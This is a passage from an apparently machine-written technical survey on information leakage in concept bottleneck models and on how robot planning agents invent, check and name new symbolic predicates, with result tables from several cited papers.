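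where $\lambda$ sets how much accurate concepts matter compared with accurate decisions. A person can read the concepts and correct a wrong one, and the head then makes a new decision. Unlike the driving network, the model also has to learn the rule, which it can get wrong even if its concepts are accurate.

However, concept values are usually numbers between 0 and 1, so they can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose the table-cleaning robot used a bottleneck model to choose its next skill, and the value of OnTable(car) were 0.98 when the car is in the open and 0.85 when it is right against the box. Both values count as true, so the concept looks accurate. But the head can learn to pick up the car when the value is above 0.9 and to push the box away when it is below. The robot then behaves as if it had a symbol for "too close to grasp", but the display doesn't show one.

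This is leakage, which means that a concept's numerical value carries information about the task beyond what its name describes. Leakage makes corrections risky. If someone sees 0.85 and sets the value to 1, they are right that the car is on the table, but they have erased the information about the gap, and the robot attempts an impossible grasp.

Training encourages this when the set of concepts is incomplete. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Its concepts include the tumour's grade, which is how aggressive it looks, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the concept values also carry information about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

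### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues compare how much a concept's predicted value $\hat{c}_i$ tells us about the decision $y$ with how much the true concept $c_i$ does:

$$\text{leakage}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the decision, and $I(\hat{c}_i; y)$ is how much knowing $\hat{c}_i$ reduces it. If the true concept removes 30% of the uncertainty and the predicted value removes 45%, the score is 0.15.

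They also compared pairs of models that look equally good by ordinary measures. The last column shows how much less accurate a model is, when given the true value of every concept, than a head trained on true concepts.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Decision accuracy | Shortfall after full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers, concepts as probabilities | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Table of numbers, concepts as unbounded scores | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
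| 3D shapes, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3D shapes, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

Accuracy did not distinguish the models in each pair, but the leakage score did. Across eight data sets, the score's correlation with the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, and very high values often spoiled training.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage across all the concepts together. They train one classifier to predict the decision from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts, and count the second classifier's advantage as leakage. They tested this mainly on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates generally rose and fell with the true amount, and were higher with 50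 concepts than with 200. Some were negative, which is impossible for a quantity of information, so small differences between models may not mean much.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the training objective. The objective rewards a value for predicting its concept but not for excluding other information, so in the worst case a value could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

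Researchers tested this by leaving some properties out of the concept set and measuring how much a model's internal values reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond what the concepts explain. They also built a strict version with a penalty for any information that the concept label does not predict.

| Data set | Left-out information: ordinary network | Left-out information: bottleneck model | Left-out information: strict version | Accuracy: bottleneck model | Accuracy: strict version |
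|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (artificial) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (artificial) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the bird photographs, the bottleneck model kept as much left-out information as a network with no bottleneck. On Shapes3D, it kept about a fifth of the information about the scene's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. The title is therefore fair for the standard design with numerical values, but too sweeping for models whose head receives only yes-or-no concepts. Two such variants scored about 24% on MPI3D and 30% on Shapes3D, much like the strict version, so their decisions passed through a bottleneck.

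How much accuracy is lost by removing leakage depends on how much the concepts leave out. In the two artificial data sets, the concepts barely predict the answer, and accuracy collapses without the leaked information. On photographs, the strict version lost only two to four points of accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it also removed very little leakage. Almudévar and colleagues say that the lower accuracy is not a flaw, because it shows that the model relies less on information outside the named concepts, but a hospital choosing between two diagnostic models might still consider it one.

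With milder penalties, the strict version responded best to corrections on CIFAR-10 and the bird data, while ordinary bottleneck models sometimes made more errors as the researchers corrected more concepts. On the animal data, where leakage was already low, all models responded about equally well.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that concept sets are nearly always incomplete in practice, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. He therefore proposes to control leakage instead of removing it. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. First, the unnamed part of the model's internal values, $R$, must contain whatever the input $X$ reveals about the answer $Y$ beyond the named concepts $C$:

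$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

Second, the information about each concept must be in the part that a correction changes. To encourage this, he trains the model with an added intervention loss, which is the task loss after every concept is set to its true value.

His main test used the bird data with only 22 concepts. The leaky model had 500 additional values without names.

| | No leakage | Leaky, with intervention loss |
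|---|---|---|
| Species right | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept score (maximum 100) | 93.9 | 93.7 |

The leaky model also benefited more from corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species matched those of the model without leakage, compared with 4.5 for two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting point. Without the intervention loss, the overlap was only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when the concepts are incomplete, but the intervention loss restored the response in the models he tested.

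These results refute the claim that leakage always makes correction useless. They are weaker evidence that the leaky model is just as easy to understand. Comparing the five largest weights does not show how much the 500 unnamed values contribute together, and the gain of 26 percentage points must come largely from them. He argues that if the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. But that model's decision depends only on the displayed values, so a reader can trace a wrong answer to them. A reader of the leaky model sees nearly the same 22 values and cannot tell when the unnamed values determined the prediction.

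### Corrections that do harm

The intervention loss covers the case where someone corrects every concept, but a busy doctor or bird expert will correct only one or two. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, study these partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They prove that an accurate correction can do any amount of harm even when the second condition for benign leakage holds exactly and the first holds arbitrarily closely.

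The head may have learned to compensate for the concept detector's mistakes. For example, if a detector always gets red lights wrong in fog, and the model's unnamed values record the fog, the head can learn that "no red light" in fog means "stop". If a passenger then corrects the value to "red light", the car drives on.

To see how common this is, Verghese and colleagues chose 80 sets of 50 concepts from the bird data and trained three leaky models on each. They corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders, and called a point in the sequence harmful if the average loss there was higher than before any correction.

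With the intervention loss alone, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but 91.2% of the sequences passed through at least one harmful point. The researchers then added a second penalty. If $\ell_S$ is the loss after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct, the penalty is the average of

$$\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S),$$

so the model pays whenever one more correction makes things worse. This reduced the share of sequences with a harmful point to 51.4% and the average size of the worst harm by 93%. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%. The harm was greater when the chosen concepts left out more of what mattered for the task.

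The 91.2% figure is the share of 50-correction sequences in which the loss rose above its starting level at any point, even slightly. It is less alarming than it sounds, because it is not the chance that a particular correction does harm. But the experiment also tested the models under favorable conditions, since every correction was accurate and real people make mistakes. Leakage cannot explain all of the harm, because correcting one concept but not a related one can produce a combination that was absent from the head's training data, even if the concepts are complete.

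All these leakage experiments concern classification, so applying them to agents takes some inference. A planner that accepts only true-or-false atoms receives OnTable(car) whether the classifier's output was 0.98 or 0.85. Such an agent can still suffer from reasoning shortcuts, but it cannot choose a skill based on the classifier's exact output. An agent that receives probabilities, such as the one that fetches coffee with a 65% belief, could do so.

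A hierarchical agent also needs leakage less than a classifier does, because its low-level skills can handle many details that no symbol names. But if the gap beside the car should change which skill the high level chooses, the robot needs a new predicate.

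## Can a vocabulary grow without becoming unreadable?

The table-cleaning robot may wipe the table only when no toy is on it. Suppose its vocabulary contains OnTable, InBox, Holding, HandEmpty and Clean, but no predicate for "no toy is on the table". The operator for wiping takes a cloth and a table, so its preconditions can mention those two objects but no particular toy:

```
WipeTable(?cloth, ?table)
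   must hold before:   Holding(?cloth)
   becomes true:       Clean(?table)
```

The planner can now wipe the table before packing the toys. Every step of that plan satisfies its preconditions, but the cloth sweeps the toys off the table. An engineer could write the duck and the car into the operator by name, but that rule would not cover a third toy. Wang and colleagues train their robot with two toys and test it with three.

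### Computing the missing symbol

A derived predicate repairs the operator:

$$\text{NoToyOnTable}(table) \iff \text{for every } toy:\ \text{not OnTable}(toy, table).$$

The predicate NoToyOnTable needs no new classifier, but it does not fit the usual form of an operator, which has the same effects every time. Picking up the car makes NoToyOnTable true if the car was the last toy on the table, but leaves it false if the duck is still there. A learning program that looks for a consistent effect finds none, so it cannot build a working operator for wiping.

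The solution is to let operators change only the basic atoms and to recompute the derived ones after each step:

| Step | Toys on the table afterwards | NoToyOnTable |
|---|---|---|
| Start | duck, car | false |
| Pick up the duck | car | false |
| Put the duck in the box | car | false |
| Pick up the car | none | true |

Derived predicates can appear in an operator's preconditions but never in its effects. *VisualPredicator* stated this rule in 2024, although Wang and colleagues list its method among those that often fail to distinguish derived predicates from basic ones.

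In their simulated version of the table-cleaning task, their own method solved 93.4% of new tasks with the rule and none without it. Adding the rule to IVNTR, which finds its predicates by searching through patterns of change, raised its success rate from 0% to 91.6%.

A derived predicate is easy to understand because its definition fits on one line and uses words the reader already knows. But it inherits errors from the predicates it is built from. If the classifier for OnTable misses one toy, NoToyOnTable comes out true and the robot wipes the table. A derived predicate also cannot add information. A car in the open and a car one centimetre from the box have the same atoms, so no formula over those atoms can express "too close to grasp". Expressing that requires a new basic predicate with its own classifier.

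### A language model proposes, data decide

UniPred, the method of Wang and colleagues, invents basic predicates in six steps:

1. People supply the types of object, the skills, the goal predicates, the fixed properties and some demonstrations. For tasks with images, a program crops each object out of the picture and a vision model turns the crop into a list of numbers.
2. A language model (GPT-4o, from 2024) completes this partial description with new predicates and a pattern of change for each.
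3. A small network learns to detect each predicate from its pattern. If an action should leave an atom alone, the network pays a penalty when its outputs before and after the action differ. If the action should change the atom, the target outputs are $(1-t)/2$ before and $(1+t)/2$ after, where $t$ is 1 for "becomes true" and −1 for "becomes false". For Holding(car), picking up the car gives the targets 0 and 1.
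4. The program measures the network's error on demonstrations it has not trained on and reports it to the language model as a score from 0 to 100. The language model then proposes another pattern. Predicates with a low enough error enter a pool.
5. A search picks predicates from the pool one at a time, according to how much they help planning. Whenever it picks one, it adds negated and "for every" versions to the candidates, which is how NoToyOnTable can arise.
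6. The program assembles the operators. The effects come from the patterns, and the preconditions are the atoms that held before every successful use of the skill.

IVNTR trains its networks in the same way, but without a language model.

| Domain | New tasks solved, UniPred | New tasks solved, IVNTR | Learning time, UniPred | Learning time, IVNTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 95.2% | 94.0% | 20 min | 85 min |
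| Blocks | 81.6% | 73.2% | 68 min | 216 min |
| Tools | 100% | 100% | 196 min | 753 min |

The language model made learning three to four times faster, but it is doubtful that it also led to better predicates. UniPred solved more of the new tasks in Blocks, but Wang and colleagues describe its success as matching IVNTR's in all three domains.

Checking the language model's proposals mattered far more than making them. Using its first description without refinement cut average success on new tasks in four simulated domains from 94.2% to 25.0%. When the refinement loop stayed but the model was told only whether each proposal had passed, success was about the same, at 94.4%, but learning took about 16% longer. A larger vocabulary did not help in Satellites, where four basic predicates were enough for nearly perfect results and asking for more only added learning time.

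The vocabulary therefore stays small, but its predicates do not yet have descriptive English names. One invented predicate is labeled P_toy_table_0, and the precondition for wiping requires it to be false for every toy. The label shows only that the predicate relates a toy to a table. A reader will guess that it means OnTable, which may well be right but needs to be checked.

### Correct predicates, wrong answers

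An agent may fail because it lacks a symbol or because it misjudges when a symbol applies. Wang and colleagues separated these two problems in a test of Pix2Pred, a system developed by Athalye and colleagues. In Pix2Pred, a vision-language model proposes the predicates and judges from each image which ones are true.

On photographs of a real table, Pix2Pred failed to propose HandEmpty and gave inconsistent answers about cluttered scenes, so it never produced a usable model. The researchers then replaced parts of the system with correct answers. The results table shows how often each version produced a workable plan for cleaning a table and for fetching objects from behind obstacles.

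| Version | Cleaning, training scenes | Cleaning, new scenes | Fetching, training scenes | Fetching, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Pred with correct predicates | 47.3% | 33.3% | 22.0% | 18.0% |
| Pix2Pred with correct predicates and some correct labels | 87.3% | 73.3% | 59.3% | 87.3% |
| UniPred | 94.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 98.0% |

Even with a perfect vocabulary, Pix2Pred failed in two thirds of its attempts to clean new scenes. Labels for a single relation, whether the robot is near the box, accounted for most of the difference. Adding predicates in response to such failures would make the plan harder to read and give the vision model more questions it could answer incorrectly.

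Each column covers only five scenes. GPT-4o judged the images, and a current model would probably do better. UniPred also had the advantage of training its classifiers on 20 demonstrations of each task. With unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, these classifiers were right about InBox 97% of the time and about HandEmpty 88% of the time. They reached this accuracy only after training on many artificially altered copies of the demonstrations.

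*VisualPredicator* also reports properties that the system could name but not reliably detect in images. Its robot had to avoid blocks that were too heavy to lift. The language model sensibly proposed IsWood and IsMetal, but the vision model could not tell the materials apart in the simulator's images. The researchers tried black and white blocks, which did not help, and then used green and red ones. In a coffee-making task, the vision model could not judge whether a jug was full, so the researchers supplied IsJugFilled themselves. They could recolour simulated blocks to suit the classifier, but the owner of a real robot can't do this with heavy objects, and a robot that judges weight by colour will be wrong when a heavy block is green.

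### Naming a symbol after the agent has learned it

The other route to a larger vocabulary reverses the order. The agent forms categories from its own experience, and people look for names afterwards.

In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) trained an agent to play Go on a 7 × 7 board and sorted its network's internal values into 64 numbered clusters. A second policy then chose each move from the current cluster's number alone. This policy won 99.1% of its games against GnuGo, a standard Go program, about the same as the original agent's 98.5%.

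The clusters are easy to test by intervention. Pravetz took 500 positions, replaced each one's cluster with five others, and found that the move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. In another test, the agent played random legal moves whenever the position belonged to a chosen cluster. For cluster C16, which covers 15.4% of positions, this cut the agent's wins from 100% to 51.8%. For C47, which covers 33.0%, wins fell only to 90.6%.

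So the clusters control the agent's moves, unlike a caption that the agent merely displays. But the policy has no other description of the board, so changing the cluster number had to change the move unless the policy assigned both clusters the same one. The drop for C16 shows that random moves do harm in those positions, but it doesn't show what the positions have in common. Even the win rate is weak evidence of strategy. Another of Pravetz's agents still won 98% of its games after putting every position it met into a single cluster, which left its policy unable to distinguish between positions.

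Suppose someone wants to call C16 "group under attack". Four kinds of evidence would justify the name:

- People who know only the name can tell which new positions belong to C16, including positions that look similar but don't belong.
- Adding or removing an attack on the board moves the position into or out of C16, while other changes of similar size do not.
- Switching the policy's input to C16 produces a defensive move, not just a different one.
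- The name still fits after someone repeats the clustering or retrains the agent.

Pravetz leaves the pairing of clusters with language to future work, so nobody has run the first three tests. The evidence on the fourth is unfavourable. Repeating the clustering on the same data with different random starting points gave groupings with an adjusted Rand index of only 0.21, where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. Pravetz partly attributes this to arbitrary numbering, but the index ignores numbering, so the low value means that many positions that share a cluster in one run are in different clusters in another. A second measure, at 0.59, suggests that some of the structure is stable, but a name for C16 would still be safe only for the one trained model in which someone had tested it.

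Some clusters are not worth naming. In the Atari game Breakout, the same method cut the agent's score from 15.1 points per life to 0.3, no better than random play. The right move depends on where the ball is heading, and the clusters did not capture this.

In *From End-to-end to Step-by-step*, Wang, Wang and colleagues let an agent add unnamed categories whenever it fails repeatedly. The agent explores at random, clusters the new images into a new abstract state, and learns a skill that leads from there to a state it already knows. In a series of grid worlds, its reward collapsed at each harder level and recovered once it had added a state. The paper describes the result in terms of keys and doors, but the agent never used these words. On unfamiliar maps, it succeeded less than 10% of the time before further training.

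### Adding a predicate after a failure

Methods that start from words can also add symbols after failures. The agent in *VisualPredicator* begins with little more than its goal predicates and nearly empty operators, tries to solve its training tasks, and learns from plans that fail. It prompts a vision-language model in three ways: by showing it states where a skill worked and where it failed, by showing it images from before and after a successful action, and by asking for logical extensions of existing predicates.

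Each new predicate is a short Python program with a name. JugTilted, for example, is true if the jug's recorded rotation differs from zero by more than 0.1. Others, such as Holding, first check whether the gripper is open and then query the vision model. An engineer can read the program to see what the name means, except where the program relies on the vision model's output. In one run of the coffee task, the agent began with 800 failed plans. After eight rounds, no plan failed, and the agent had kept 9 of the 46 proposed predicates.

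*SkillWrapper* gives a more exact rule for when a new predicate is needed. Either a skill succeeded once and failed once although the operators predicted success both times, or a success and a failure produced the same change in the abstract state. The grasp that works in the open and fails next to the box is an example of the first case. The language model would receive both pairs of images and propose a predicate that distinguishes them, perhaps "nothing is within a finger's width of the toy". The program then relearns the operators with this predicate and checks them against every recorded attempt. Ideally, each success has at least one operator that allows it, and no operator allows a failure.

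The researchers compared this method with several others in a simulated kitchen. Some of the test problems were impossible, so the correct response to those was to find no plan.

| Vocabulary | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible problems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 81.0% | 58.1% | 100% |
| Eight fixed predicates from the simulator | 79.0% | 22.0% | 42.0% |
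| Grown by SkillWrapper's rule | 74.0% | 40.0% | 100% |
| Grown by asking for predicates in batches | 23.3% | 1.7% | 63.3% |

The eight fixed predicates were meant to describe every state of the kitchen, but none indicated whether an object had nothing on top of it. The planner therefore tried to take items from the bottom of a stack. This hardly mattered on easy problems, so a designer who tested only those would not have noticed that a predicate was missing.

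The last row shows the opposite problem, where too many predicates gave the operators redundant conditions and the planner rejected actions that would have worked. Even one unnecessary predicate can do this. SkillWrapper sometimes added "on the cutting board", which split its records into groups too small to rule out accidental preconditions.

Accidental preconditions make operators hard to read even when every predicate is clear. SkillWrapper's nine kitchen predicates all have plain definitions, but one of its operators for picking something up has eight preconditions. Three of them require that the robot not be holding a particular object, which already follows from its hand being empty. The system does not look for predicates that are synonyms or opposites. Defining "hand empty" as a derived predicate would let a program delete such repetitions.

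Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ExoPredicator*, extend the approach to events that continue without the robot, such as a jug filling under a tap. In their example, a plan fails because water spills, and the agent adds what it was missing and makes a plan that works. A rule for such an event lists what must hold at the start, what must stay true throughout, what changes at the end and how long this is likely to take. To choose a set of predicates $\Psi$, the program looks for the highest value of

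$$p(D \mid L_\Psi)\; p(L_\Psi)\; p(\Psi),$$

where $D$ is the recorded experience and $L_\Psi$ the rules learned with those predicates. The first factor rewards rules that fit the records, the second rewards short rules, and the third rewards a small vocabulary. This favours readability, although the program counts symbols and cannot tell whether anyone understands them.

### Rechecking old rules and plans

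A new predicate can make old rules wrong or incomplete, so in every round the agent in *VisualPredicator* relearns its operators from all its recorded attempts. A rule can still fit all the records and be too narrow. An agent that has only filled one cup may conclude that the jug must be in the coffee machine before it can pour, because the jug was there every time. Given several cups, it would then put the jug back in the machine before filling each one. The researchers prevent this by preferring the shortest preconditions that still separate successes from failures.

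Rules can also go out of date when the world changes. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, describes an agent that repairs individual rules. If a rule turns out to hold in more situations than its preconditions cover, the agent widens them. If an observation contradicts a rule, the agent splits the rule to exclude the exception and writes a new rule to cover it. When lava in a maze suddenly became harmless, this agent learned to use the resulting shortcut, but Dreamer, an agent with a neural model of the world, never found it. Dreamer adapted sooner when a different key began to open the door. Local repairs are easier for a person to follow than a complete set of new operators, because only a few lines change.

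Stored plans need checking too. After an engineer adds NoToyOnTable to the operator for wiping, a program can step through each old plan and flag any that wipes too early, using only the old OnTable atoms. But the old abstract states contain no value for a new basic predicate, so the program has to run the new classifier on the stored images. A robot that saves only its atoms cannot recheck its old plans for that predicate.

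### Who approves a new symbol?

In these systems, the decision to keep a symbol belongs to a score.

| Method | What decides whether a predicate stays | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | classifier error, then usefulness for planning | goals, fixed properties, skills, demonstrations |
| VisualPredicator | separation of successes from failures, later usefulness for planning | goals, skills, sometimes a predicate the vision model cannot judge |
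| SkillWrapper | fit with all recorded attempts | skills and types of object |
| ExoPredicator | fit with experience, with a preference for fewer predicates | basic predicates, operators for the robot's own actions, one or two demonstrations |

Language models can add further tests. A prompt in *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) asks a model to invent a planning problem that would check a doubtful predicate or action. Such tests are useful, but they do not show whether a person would apply the word in the same way. *SkillWrapper* describes an earlier system, InterPreT, as relying on human guidance, and presents working without people as an advance.

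*SYMBOLIZER* (2026) keeps names consistent by forbidding its vision-language model to introduce symbols while it works. Someone therefore has to write a list in advance that covers every object and predicate but is short enough not to confuse the model. *TANDEM* leaves any step with an invented predicate to a person, who operates the robot by remote control, so every such step takes up human time.

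These papers report little about how much human time a growing vocabulary takes. For UniPred's real-robot tests, people recorded 20 demonstrations per task by remote control and divided the videos into actions by hand, but the paper does not report how long this took. None of the four methods in the table includes a step where a person approves a name, so the time that step would take has to be estimated.

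Wang and colleagues used 100 images per predicate to test a classifier on new objects. If a person needs five seconds to label an image, that is about eight minutes per predicate. The nine predicates from the coffee-making run would take an hour and a quarter, and all 46 candidates more than six hours. It therefore makes sense to filter the candidates by score first and have a person test only those that remain. Most of that work would have to be repeated whenever someone retrained the classifiers, because a predicate could keep its name but change its meaning.

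A person who sees only the predicates that were kept will not learn which ones were removed because of their score. These could include Damaged(toy) if no training task penalised damage. The owner of the toys could read through 46 names in a minute or two and restore Damaged(toy).
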